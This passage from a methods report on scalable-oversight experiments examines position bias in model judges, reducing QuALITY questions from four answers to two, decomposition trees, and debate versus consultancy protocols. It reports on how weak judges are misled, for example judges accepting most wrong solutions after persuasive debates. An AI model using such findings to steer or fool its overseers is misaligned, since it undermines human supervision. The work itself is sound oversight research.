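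The team expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident whenever swapping the two answers reversed its verdict. Its confidence was lower in those cases on average, but in 25% of them it was still above 98%. Discarding uncertain verdicts will therefore not remove all the verdicts that depend on the order.

Judging in both orders makes the cost of this bias easy to calculate. If a judge picks the same position both times, it is right once and wrong once. A judge that does this on a share *f* of the questions can't have an average accuracy above

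1 − *f*/2.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four model judges compared pairs of news summaries of nearly equal length, with the article in view. When they had to name a winner, they picked the same position in both orders for 24% to 53% of pairs (*f*), depending on the judge and the layout. If one summary in each pair were correct, a judge with an *f* of 53% could be right at most 73.5% of the time across both orders. The judges usually preferred the summary next to the article, whether it came first or second.

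The authors think a judge falls back on position when it has to choose but sees little difference in quality. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality. This suggests that order will matter more in a two-answer question with a strong distractor than in one with a weak distractor. But the evidence from summaries is mixed, since the pairs on which judges reversed themselves were hardly more similar in wording than the others. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because similar wording is a poor measure of similar quality and almost all the pairs were close paraphrases.

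Zarei and colleagues gave judges a third option, "equal", and had them assess the summaries on separate criteria before deciding. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in every combination of judge and layout. The experiment didn't measure whether the verdicts were correct, and in a debate with one correct answer, a judge who answers "equal" is effectively abstaining.

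Newer and larger models tend to have less position bias, but the amount found depends on how researchers measure it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counted verdicts that failed to reverse when the answers swapped places, and found rates of 25% to 76% in three fairly small models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far a judge's rate of choosing the first position departed from 50%, and found gaps from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. The second measure can miss inconsistent judges, because a model that favours the first position on some questions and the second on others may have a gap of zero. Experimenters should therefore count reversals on their own debate transcripts.

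This check takes fewer orders with two answers than with four. Two orders are enough to put each of two answers in both positions. With four answers, it takes at least four of the 24 possible orders to put each answer in every position once.

The order in which the debaters speak can also matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier work had found that a judge may favour the second speaker when that speaker can see the first one's argument. It also swapped the arguments' positions as a precaution.

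### What removing options does to a choice

No experiment described here has run the same hidden-passage debates with both four answers and two. The evidence on removing options comes from other tasks and applies to debates only by analogy. The closest evidence on human test-takers comes from the psychology course in which students did better with three options than with four, even after a correction for guessing.

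The most careful recent test of models is by Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They used a commercial model that reads a short text, such as a bank customer's message, and gives a probability to each label on a list. They first offered the correct label and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third label. This reverses the two-answer reduction, so removing an option should have an effect equal and opposite to that of adding it.

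Under the proportional choice model, adding a third label should leave the ratio between the first two unchanged. Rajput and colleagues found that every kind of third label changed this ratio by more than the random variation between runs. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically shifted the log-odds between the first two by about 0.2, enough to move a 70% preference to 74% or 66%.

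These shifts largely cancelled out across questions. Accuracy was 85.5% with two labels and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three. But on the bank messages, adding an ordinary third label changed the model's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases, and adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed it in 15%. Removing a weak option may therefore change a judge's individual verdicts while barely changing average accuracy. This matters to experimenters studying why judges get particular questions wrong.

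When the third label resembled the wrong one, it took probability from that label and moved the log-odds toward the correct label by about 0.1, enough to raise 70% to 72%. A third label similar to the correct one had no detectable effect. If debate judges behave like this model, removing an option that resembles the strongest distractor will make them slightly more likely to choose that distractor.

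Proportional choice failed most clearly with the paraphrases. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the probability of the correct label fell only from 66% to 64%, whereas under proportional choice it would have fallen to about 49%. The drop was small because the paraphrase took almost all its share from the label it copied. This supports the expectation that judges who would have chosen a near-copy of the distractor will choose the distractor itself if the near-copy is removed.

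The researchers could prevent these shifts by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label, but the model then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Comparing the labels made its answers more accurate, which fits with the results for double consultancy, although this task was much simpler and involved no arguments.

A judge in a debate may be more sensitive to the list than this model. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small general-purpose language model that read all the labels in its prompt, as a debate judge reads its answers. Adding a third label shifted its log-odds by about 1. But the model was weak at the task, and a stronger one might shift less.

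Evidence on overall accuracy is thinner. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) cites earlier work in which the number of options (two, three or four) made no significant difference to models' accuracy. Its own comparison of five options with eleven gave mixed results, depending on the task and model. Models that know most of the answers seldom have to guess, so removing options can't help them much. A judge that can't read the story guesses more often, so its accuracy should depend more on the number of options.

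A model can do worse on question formats it wasn't trained on. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on questions with two, four, six, eight or ten options. Models did best when the test questions had the same number of options as the training questions. A mismatch generally hurt more when the training questions had fewer options than the test questions than when they had more. These models were answering questions, not judging debates, but a judge trained only on two-answer debates might have the same weakness, because it could learn to rule out one answer and get little practice choosing among several that remain.

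Research on human choice suggests a different effect: when people choose between two products, adding a third that is clearly worse than one of them but not the other can make the one it is worse than more popular. According to *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), this "attraction effect" can reverse people's preference between the original two. In a QuALITY question, a vague version of the strongest distractor might make that distractor look more precise and convincing by comparison, and removing the vague version would then help the judge. Rajput and colleagues found the opposite in their model, where a label similar to the wrong one took probability from it. The analogy is also loose, because a question about a story has a correct answer and its options have no prices or features to trade off.

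*Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) describes experiments in which seeing an inferior option drew people toward the better option it resembled, even though they couldn't choose the inferior one. If the same happens with answers to a question, the two undefended options in a debate could influence the judge as long as they stay on the screen. An experimenter who wants a two-answer question should therefore hide the other options from both the judge and the debaters, because a debater who can see them may mention them.

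## How two answers change a decomposition tree

In a debate, the advocates decide what to talk about. This is a defining feature of debate in the research agenda behind *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, where the debaters use whatever structure they find convincing. In a decomposition tree, a planner (a person or a model) writes the subquestions, and a planner who knows two of the answers will write different subquestions from one who knows all four or none.

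### The question about Si Pond

Parrish and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a question about *Spaceman on a Spree*, a science fiction story by Reynolds (1963). Si Pond, the only trained space pilot left in the world, retires at thirty against his employers' wishes. They give him a banquet and a gold watch. He then goes to Manhattan, takes an expensive hotel suite and visits the Kudos Room, a bar famous for its celebrities, where a woman called Natalie recognises him.

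The question asks what clearly showed Si's humbleness. A copy of QuALITY on the data-sharing site Hugging Face labels it as hard and lists four options, here in paraphrase:

- A. He was able to get the swank suite.
- B. The Kudos Room had a human bartender.
- C. He did not realise that the Kudos Room would consider him a celebrity (correct).
- D. He behaved quaintly at the banquet where he received the watch.

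Parrish and colleagues kept options C and D. The table shows subquestions that a planner who has not read the story might write for workers who can read it.

| Subquestion | What the story offers | When a planner would ask it |
|---|---|---|
| How does Si behave at the banquet, and what is he thinking? | He gives a halting little talk while grinning inwardly, because his employers can no longer make him fly | With two answers or four |
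| Does Si expect people in the Kudos Room to recognise him, and how does he react when someone does? | He looks around for celebrities, is disconcerted when Natalie notices his space pin, and modestly tells her that two of his flights went only to the Moon | With two answers or four |
| Is Si humbler at the banquet or in the Kudos Room? | In the Kudos Room | Only with C and D |
| How does Si get the suite? | He picks a hotel he has seen on television and pays with his credit card | Only with four answers |
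| What does the human bartender show about Si? | He is astonished and tries to look sophisticated | Only with four answers |
| Where in the story does Si play himself down or show off? | He plays down his flights in the bar, but wears the pin for prestige | Most likely with no answers |

Comparing the two scenes directly makes sense only if the planner knows that one of them contains the answer. Dropping A and B also removes the hotel and bartender branches, but this saves little work here because a planner could dismiss both options from their wording. A luxurious suite does not suggest humility, and the bartender option does not describe something Si did.

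Two answers also let the tree stop early. If the first worker reports the inward grin, the top of the tree can reject D and choose C without anyone reading the bar scene. With four answers, rejecting D leaves three. If each check gives a certain verdict and the answers are checked in random order, a two-answer tree always stops after one check. A four-answer tree stops when it reaches the correct answer or has rejected the three wrong ones, which takes 2.25 checks on average.

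A tree that stops after the banquet answers the question correctly but does not check how well the story supports C. The support is mixed. Si does not count himself among the celebrities he hopes to see, but he has put on his space pin because "a bit of prestige" does no harm on a night out. A planner who wants to test whether the tree can justify its answers, not just pick them, has to forbid early stopping.

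The tree may still produce better evidence than an advocate would. The writer who defended C for Parrish and colleagues did not quote the modest remark about the Moon flights. The writer who defended D quoted passages about money and the watch, but nothing about how Si behaved at the banquet. Workers assigned one scene each would probably have found both pieces of evidence.

The choice of distractor can change the tree as much as the number of answers. Another question about the same story asks why Gubelin, one of Si's employers, resents his retirement. The correct answer is that he fears the end of space exploration. In the annotations on Hugging Face, three of the five hurried readers chose the answer that he hates the welfare state. All three untimed readers answered correctly, and two of them picked a different option as the best distractor, that he wants to avoid the effort of training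 a new pilot. If the experimenter keeps the welfare-state answer, the planner can ask whether Gubelin is angrier about society or about the space program. If the experimenter keeps the training answer, the tree needs a finer distinction. Gubelin does worry about how long training would take, but his reason is that the program could lose its funding because of the delay. The same passage therefore supports both answers until someone asks why the delay matters.

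### Three ways to build the tree

A planner can look for whatever separates the answers, such as whether Si is humbler at the banquet or in the bar. Two answers require one comparison, whereas four make six possible pairs, of which a knockout needs to compare only three.

*What we do and why* (2019), by Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break up reasoning tasks, describes a tree built entirely from two-answer choices. A judge who cannot see a text has to decide which of two experts' answers is honest, and may ask up to six questions first. The experts answer each question, one honestly and one maliciously, and a different judge chooses between those answers in the same way. The process ends when a judge chooses without asking anything. Even if the question at the top had four options, every question below it would have two answers. Errors can also build up, because if a judge relies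 on three replies and each has an 80% chance of being honest, all three are honest only about half the time.

A comparison produces a winner even when neither answer has good support. If an experimenter mistakenly paired A with D, the tree would compare the hotel with the banquet and return D, because the halting talk is a little humbler than the luxury suite. Nothing in the result would show that anything was wrong.

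Checking each answer separately avoids this problem, because both can fail. Ought (2020) tested such checks on claims about reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against each step. Participants who had not read the review then judged the steps one at a time without seeing the rest of the tree, and a claim passed only if every step did.

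With its deepest trees, which averaged about four steps, Ought accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. People who saw only the claims guessed correctly on 20 of 51, no better than chance. Ought chose the passing thresholds after seeing the judgments, and two other settings lowered accuracy from 69% to 59% and 55%, so these acceptance rates are probably too favorable.

They can still illustrate how a strict check affects a question with several answers. Suppose the correct answer passes 42% of the time and each wrong answer 4%, independently. With two answers, neither passes on 56% of questions. A tree that guesses whenever the checks do not single out one answer is right 69% of the time with two answers, but only 52% with four. A tree that answers only when exactly one option passes answers 42% of questions with two answers and is right on 94% of those. With four answers, it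 answers 43% of questions but is right on only 85% of those, because three wrong answers might pass by mistake.

When a tree checks each answer separately, nobody compares the two. Rajput and colleagues tested a commercial model that was less accurate when it assessed each label separately, and a tree may also be less accurate this way when both answers to a story question are partly true.

The planner can also ignore the options and have the tree produce a free answer, which is then matched to an option. *PEARL* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-4 on QuALITY. The model first listed 81 reusable actions, such as finding an event or analysing a relationship. For each new question, it combined some of these into a plan without seeing the story or the options. It then carried out the steps in turn with the story in view, wrote a free answer, and matched that to one of the four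 options. Cutting the options to two would change only the matching step in this tree.

For the Si question, the free answer might be that he plays down his flights when Natalie praises him. No option mentions this. Matching it to C is easy if the only alternative is D, since the conversation takes place in the Kudos Room, where C is set. With all four options, a careless match on location could pick B, which is set in the same room.

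If the free answer fits none of the options, a forced match will still be right about half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Allowing the matcher to reply "no match" exposes these cases. Having people check a sample also helps, because Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4's matches agreed considerably but not perfectly with human annotators' matches.

### What the workers see

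Workers who see both answers know which scenes to search. This saves effort but can change what they report. A worker asked for signs of humility at the banquet can truthfully report the halting talk and leave out the inward grin from the same sentence. A worker who searches for the word "quaint" from option D will find "quaintness" in the story's first paragraph, where it describes the watch.

Ought ran into the same difficulty with film reviews. A short quotation often supported a false claim, while the context that contradicted the claim was spread over the whole review. In one case, the words "kids" and "brats" seemed to show that a film was about high-school students, but the reviewer meant immature adults. A worker looking for support for a particular answer is likely to pick such quotations and may stop reading after finding one.

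Two answers narrow the search more than four do. Workers comparing only C and D have no reason to read about the journey to the hotel, where Si says that nothing is too good for him. That remark is evidence against his humility, and so indirectly against the correct answer.

The obvious remedy is to give workers only their subquestions. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a method where a model writes subquestions, answers them, and writes more until it has the information it needs. The paper predicts that misleading features of the original question will influence the reasoning less, as long as the subquestions don't repeat them. That is hard to ensure when the planner knows the answers. For example, the subquestion "How does Si behave at the banquet?" reveals half of option D.

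Instructions can also leak the expected answer through background material. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), a system for predicting world events has a planner write up to five subquestions for colleagues who do not know the main question. The planner also writes a background summary for each subquestion, which could easily reveal the answer it expects. PEARL goes further and hides the options from the planner too, but the planner may then never ask about the banquet or the bar.

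An experimenter can test for steering by running the same questions under three conditions:

| Condition | The planner sees | The workers see |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The question and both answers | Their subquestions and both answers |
| Workers blind | The question and both answers | Only their subquestions |
| Planner and workers blind | Only the question | Only their subquestions |

The open and workers-blind conditions should use the same subquestions, word for word. Any difference in the workers' reports then comes from seeing the answers, apart from variation between runs, which the experimenter can measure by running one condition twice. The third condition shows how much the answers affect the planner. In all three conditions, the experimenter should record which scenes the workers quote as well as the final accuracy, because steering a worker to the right scene may help more than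 narrowing the search hurts.

Showing workers two wrong answers is a more sensitive test. The experimenter shows them answers A and D, leaves the subquestions unchanged, and compares their reports on the banquet with those of workers who saw no answers. If the workers who saw A and D describe a humbler banquet, they have been finding support for whatever they were shown. None of the decomposition experiments described here includes such a test, though all three conditions are easy to run when the workers are models.

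### Combining noisy scores

However the tree gathers its evidence, the top often has to turn the reports into a score for each answer and pick the highest. The number of answers then affects accuracy even if the workers' reports are equally good. Suppose every score contains random noise with the same normal distribution, independent of the others, and the correct answer would lead each rival by *d* standard deviations if there were no noise. Against one rival, it wins with probability

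Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The √2 appears because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either. With a lead of one standard deviation, the correct answer wins 76% of the time.

With several rivals it has to beat all of them at once. The probability is

∫ φ(*x*) Φ(*x* + *d*₁) Φ(*x* + *d*₂) Φ(*x* + *d*₃) d*x*,

where *x* is the noise in the correct answer's score, φ is the normal density, and *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the leads over the three rivals.

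| Rivals | Correct answer's lead, in standard deviations | Correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 76% |
| Three, equally strong | 1, 1, 1 | 55% |
| Three, two of them weak | 1, 2, 2 | 70% |
| Three, two of them very weak | 1, 3, 3 | 75% |

An experimenter who cuts four equally tempting options to two can therefore gain 21 points without improving the tree. If the dropped options are as weak as A and B seem to be, the gain is about one point.

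The rows are still not comparable after correcting for chance. The two-answer tree covers 52% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, and the tree with three equal rivals covers 40%. With two very weak rivals, the figure rises to 67% because the tree gets credit for rejecting options that had little chance of winning.

More workers help by averaging out the noise. Suppose eight workers, each as noisy as before, score the answers. With two answers, four workers can score each one, which doubles the lead relative to the noise and raises accuracy to 92%. With four equally tempting answers, only two workers can score each one, and accuracy is about 68%. But averaging reduces only the errors that workers make independently. If all four workers assigned to the banquet miss the inward grin, their average score for D will be as misleading as one worker's.

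### Questions that need a tree

None of the experiments described here runs the same tree on both the two-answer and four-answer versions of a story question. The existing results give some idea of which questions are worth using for such a comparison.

Many QuALITY questions may need very little decomposition. *L-Eval* (2023), which presents a set of tests for models that read long texts, reports that most of the 202 questions examined, on 20 of the stories, could be answered by extracting paragraphs. A tree for such a question has one worker who finds the right paragraph and someone who compares it with the options. Removing two options shortens the comparison but doesn't change the search.

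Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that decomposition helps only on some questions. They used 698 questions that annotators had rated as needing a long stretch of the text, and 302 that needed less.

| Method with GPT-4 | Long-context questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.3% | 79.1% | 68.8% |
| Reasoning step by step | 65.9% | 77.2% | 69.3% |
| PEARL | 70.9% | 77.8% | 73.0% |

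PEARL gained 6.6 points over direct answers on the long-context questions and lost 1.3 on the others. Under the guessing model, matching answers to two options instead of four would shrink the 6.6-point gain to 4.4 points, making it harder to detect. Models newer than GPT-4 handle long texts much better and may gain less from a plan.

Questions about mood, character or subtext need the most text and are the hardest to split. Ought's method wrongly rejected 12 true claims under one setting, and in six of those cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. A reviewer might make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without writing one sentence that a worker could quote as evidence. Experimenters who drew debate trees for a short story had similar trouble, because readers often could not say what in the text had given them an impression. When ten quotations each support an answer weakly,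 someone has to judge whether they add up to a strong case or repeat the same point. A rule that rejects an answer for its weakest step will handle such evidence badly, since every step is weak.

The question about Si is partly of this kind. His humility shows in a disconcerted reply, a request to be called by his first name and one modest remark, none of which proves much alone. A two-answer tree can avoid weighing them by using the inward grin at the banquet. A four-answer tree would first have to rule out the answers about the hotel and the bartender, though in this case that takes no reading.

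## Other formats and how to check a reduction before relying on it

The main objection to the two-answer format is that the judge knows exactly one answer is correct, whereas someone overseeing a real AI system may be offered only wrong answers. Khan and colleagues' human judges were right in 88% of debates. If the two answers included the correct one in only 80% of debates, and the judges never rejected both, their accuracy would fall to about 70%, because they would always endorse a wrong answer in the other 20%.

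There is some evidence that judges behave this way. Elasky and Nakasako (2026), in *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight*, had two participants write their own solutions to a problem and let the judge accept both, one or neither. The participants ran on GPT-5-mini and the judge on the weaker GPT-5-nano. On coding problems where both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after a consultancy, in which the participants defended their solutions without answering each other. Across all coding problems, it accepted 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after a consultancy, and 30% when it saw the solutions without arguments.

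The paper's explanation is that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. That conclusion is always true in a two-answer experiment, so the habit does no harm there. The result is limited, though, because both solutions were correct in 82% of the coding rounds, so the failures come from a small part of the data. The judge was also a weak model looking at code, with no hidden text.

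### The case for assigned answers

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that consultants should choose which answer to defend. One of the researchers who had used assigned answers replied in a comment that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything it says, without supervising it. When half the assigned answers are wrong, the same judge scores 50% and can do better only by telling true answers from false ones. The commenter added that the even split was meant for comparing methods of supervision, not for answering real questions.

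This is a good reason to assign answers to the advocates, but not to guarantee that one of those answers is correct. Each QuALITY question has three wrong answers, so an experimenter could assign wrong answers to both advocates in a quarter of the debates, warn the judge that this happens, and allow the verdict "neither". Those debates would measure whether judges can reject two wrong answers, while the rest would still measure whether they find the correct one.

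Assigning answers also creates a practical problem, because someone has to argue for the wrong one. Rein (2024), in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, describes a project in which people who could not program judged which of two outputs a function would produce. The team dropped the project, largely because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

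### The alternatives

| Format | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four advocates | Whether the judge finds the correct answer among all four | Twice as many advocates |
| The correct answer against each distractor in turn | How much the result depends on the distractor | Three debates per question |
| Two advocates, all four options listed | Whether the judge can reject both, if both are sometimes wrong | Debates spent on two wrong answers |
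| One proposed answer, to accept or reject | Whether the judge can assess an answer without a rival to compare | Accuracy alone can reward a judge who accepts everything |
| Advocates who choose their own answers | Whether the judge catches mistakes a model really makes | Many questions, because the advocates are usually right |

A format with four advocates, one for each option, stays closest to the original questions and keeps the guarantee that one advocate is right. It is unclear whether four arguments would help or confuse a judge.

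Running the correct answer against each distractor in turn shows whether a result depends on the choice of distractor. With human judges, each of the three debates needs a different person, because anyone who saw two of them would notice which answer appeared in both. The results can also be used to predict a four-option score. Suppose that on one question, judges choose the correct answer 70%, 85% and 90% of the time against the three distractors. If judges choose in proportion to each option's weight, the prediction for all four options is

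1 / (1 + 30/70 + 15/85 + 10/90) ≈ 58%.

An experimenter who then runs some four-option debates can see whether the prediction holds.

Showing the judge all four options while two advocates each defend one takes almost no extra work, but it is informative only if the advocates are sometimes both wrong on the same question. Otherwise, the judge can ignore the undefended options. When both advocates are wrong, the judge has no argument for either remaining option, so it is fairer to count rejecting both advocates' answers as a success than to require the correct choice.

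In an ordinary two-answer consultancy, rejecting the consultant's answer means choosing the other one, so a judge may hesitate to reject a weak case if the other answer sounds worse. Showing the judge only the proposed answer removes that comparison. Experimenters who use this format should report accuracy on correct and wrong proposals separately.

### Advocates who choose their own answers

Kenton and colleagues tested two protocols of this kind. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer to the question. In open debate, one debater, called the protagonist, does the same, and its opponent argues for the other answer. The team ran no new sessions for either protocol. It asked the advocate model, Gemini Pro 1.5, each question directly, then kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own and labelled the matching debater in each debate as the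 protagonist. Open debate has the same overall accuracy as ordinary debate because it uses the same debates. These protocols loosen the assignment of answers, but each question still has two answers, one of which is guaranteed to be correct.

Gemini chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always agreed with Gemini would get the same scores. A reader pointed out that some judges would have done better by trusting the consultant. The team then found that it had filtered the sessions by the weak judge's answers instead of the consultant's, and corrected the results.

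Judges did slightly better in open consultancy than in open debate when Gemini had chosen the correct answer, but much worse when it had chosen the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't give the numbers. Open consultancy had the higher overall accuracy on the hidden-text tasks, but much of that advantage came from Gemini choosing correctly 88% of the time, since judges mostly agreed with it.

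When the model chooses its own answer, there are also few wrong choices to study. Gemini chose wrongly on only about 46 of the 384 questions in the hidden-text tasks. If a judge is right on half of those, the 95% margin of error for the judge's accuracy on them is about 14 percentage points either way. An experimenter who wanted 100 wrong choices from a model this accurate would need more than 800 questions. The main practical advantage of assigned answers is that they supply a wrong case on every question.

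Roger had proposed a version the team did not test, in which the consultant first trains to be as convincing as possible and its choice then becomes the final answer, with no verdict from the judge. If the truth is only slightly easier to argue for and judges are erratic, a single debate is close to a coin toss, but a consultant who has learned what convinces judges on average will choose the truth every time. Roger gave a 70% probability that this would beat debate on QuALITY. Another commenter objected that an argument's persuasiveness depends on the protocol. A judge might accept a proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational if shown them separately, but would have to choose between them in a debate. Kenton's team trained no consultants, so its results don't show whether Roger's version would beat debate.

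#### Accepting or rejecting a model's own work

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* doesn't use a list of answers. A proposer writes a program or completes a visual puzzle, and a critic reads the result and agrees or disagrees with it. The judge then accepts or rejects the proposer's answer, which the researchers grade against hidden tests or the puzzle's solution. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it considers wrong, and the judge may have no correct answer to accept.

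Debate raised macro-F1, the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Elasky and Nakasako had found the opposite a few months earlier, in experiments that included a version with a critic.

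The newer paper ties success to the critic being better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and to the judge checking the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pair, judges did some checking of their own in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic took part. The follow-up post *When does debate help a weak judge* adds mathematics and reports that debate helps judges above a certain level of capability. Five pairs are too few to establish either condition firmly, but both are easy to measure before a larger experiment.

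The design would transfer to QuALITY if the proposer chose one of the four options, because its choice could then be graded against the dataset's labels. The researchers did not train any model on the judge's verdicts, and *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* notes that little work has used debate as a training signal.

#### Resolving a disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also starts from answers that models choose freely. Two different models independently answer a difficult multiple-choice question. They then exchange reasons for up to five rounds and look for the point on which they differ, and either may switch to the other's answer. The judge sees all the options and gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither model may switch.

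The team kept only the 620 questions on which exactly one of the two models was right, which again guarantees that one of the two answers is correct. An overseer without the correct answers could find the questions on which the models disagreed, but could not remove those on which both were wrong.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
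| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

The 49.2% for debate is about what a judge would get by guessing between the two defended answers. The 62.1% is also a poor measure of judging, because the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the runs that Jiang and colleagues examined, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The experiment mostly measures whether the consultants persuade each other of the correct answer.

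Always trusting the stronger consultant would have done slightly better, but an overseer may not know which one that is. When the team rebalanced the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, with an average of about 59%. The exchange therefore did more than select the stronger consultant's answer.

### The two-format check

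Most experimenters will probably keep using two answers, but they can still test whether their conclusions depend on the format. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* reports that, on questions with a hidden text, Khan's and Kenton's teams both found that debate ranked first, consultancy second, and the blind judge third. Experimenters can check whether such a ranking stays the same when they restore the other two options.

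1. Draw a random subset of the questions that pass the filters, before looking at any results.
2. Prepare a two-answer and a four-answer version of each question.
3. Run every protocol on both versions with the same judges, advocates, instructions and word limit per advocate. A human judge should see only one version of a question.
4. Have consultants defend each listed answer equally often, so that a judge who always agrees scores 50% with two answers and 25% with four.
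5. Run the blind judge on both versions.
6. Compare the order of the protocols within each format, then read the questions whose outcome changed.

The blind judge must see the same answers as the other judges. In nearly every condition that Elasky and Nakasako tested, their judge did at least as well when it saw only the solutions as when it also saw the arguments. If they had used a baseline judge that didn't see the solutions, they would have credited the arguments with a gain that came from reading the solutions.

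The table gives invented results for 200 questions. The two right-hand columns are alternative outcomes of the four-answer runs.

| Protocol | Two answers | Four answers, ranking holds | Four answers, ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 112 right (56%) | 60 right (30%) | 60 right (30%) |
| Consultancy | 140 right (70%) | 80 right (40%) | 104 right (52%) |
| Debate | 160 right (80%) | 116 right (58%) | 84 right (42%) |

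In the middle column, accuracy falls by 22 points for debate and 30 for consultancy. These drops are not a concern, because scores should fall when the accuracy expected from guessing falls. Debate is still more accurate than consultancy, and both are more accurate than the blind judge, so the experimenter can run the main experiment with two answers.

In the last column, debate leads consultancy by ten points with two answers but trails it by ten with four. Chance is unlikely to explain this reversal. With two answers, the results could overlap as in the earlier paired example, where p was 0.008. With four, if only debate was right on 20 questions and only consultancy on 40, McNemar's test gives p of about 0.01. The gap between the protocols changes by 20 points, nearly four times the standard error of that change. The experimenter should then report both formats and limit any claim about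 debate to questions with two answers.

A subset of 200 can detect a reversal of this size but not a modest change. With these counts, the check has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 15 points in the gap. If debate's lead shrank from ten points to three, the check would probably be inconclusive, and the experimenter shouldn't describe that result as agreement between the formats.

#### A false reversal

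The fourth step matters because consultancy has a hidden advantage with four answers if consultants still defend the correct one half the time.

Suppose judges believe 88% of honest consultants and find the correct answer in 24% of sessions with a dishonest one. Their accuracy is 56% if half the consultants are honest, but 40% if a quarter are. If judges score 46% with debate, consultancy is more accurate than debate in the first case and less accurate in the second, although the judging is the same. An experimenter with model judges can run a consultancy for each of the four answers and calculate both consultancy accuracies.

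#### Reading the questions that flip

In the reversed case, the debate results might break down as follows.

| | Right with four answers | Wrong with four answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with two answers** | 78 | 82 |
| **Wrong with two answers** | 6 | 34 |

Some flips are inevitable. If judges knew 120 of the answers and guessed on the other 80, about 30 questions would go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. But 82 is far more than guessing predicts, so these transcripts are worth reading closely. Repeating the two-answer debates shows how many outcomes change only because the models' responses vary.

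It helps to sort the 82 questions by which wrong answer the judge chose. Suppose that in 52 of them it picked an option that the two-answer version had dropped. The distractor that the experimenter kept may not have been the strongest for this judge, or a dropped option may have been nearly correct. In the other 30, the judge picked the distractor it had rejected before, perhaps because a decisive quotation was harder to notice in the longer transcript or because the honest debater focused on rebutting the wrong opponent. The six questions that the judge got right only with four options are worth reading too, because an additional advocate may have supplied the evidence that exposed the distractor.

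The check doesn't test the effect of guaranteeing a correct answer, because both formats include one. To test that effect, the experimenter can add debates between two wrong answers and report separately how often judges reject both.

### What a paper should report

A reader needs the following to judge a two-answer result or repeat it:

- The rule for choosing the distractor, how it breaks ties, and the pair of answers used for each question.
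- Every filter, the number of questions it removed, and whether the experimenter applied it before seeing results.
- Every session left out, by protocol, with the reason. In one of their comparisons, Jiang and colleagues lost 6 of 72 debates and 1 of 72 resolutions to failed runs. Because they report this, a reader can work out that counting all six lost debates as correct would raise debate only from 41.7% to about 47%, still far below the 66.2% for resolution.
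- The blind baseline for the same judges, questions and answers, or an explanation of why the questions differ.
- The order of the answers. Kenton and colleagues learned privately that when Khan's team judged debates in a single order, the correct answer always came first. A judge with a bias towards the first answer would look too accurate in those runs. Judging in both orders, as Khan's team also did, cancels the bias on average.
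- The unit of analysis. The check above produces 1,200 verdicts from three protocols and two formats, but it has only 200 questions, and fewer independent ones if several share a story. The paper should state the number of stories, questions, judges and verdicts, and which of these the error bars treat as independent.
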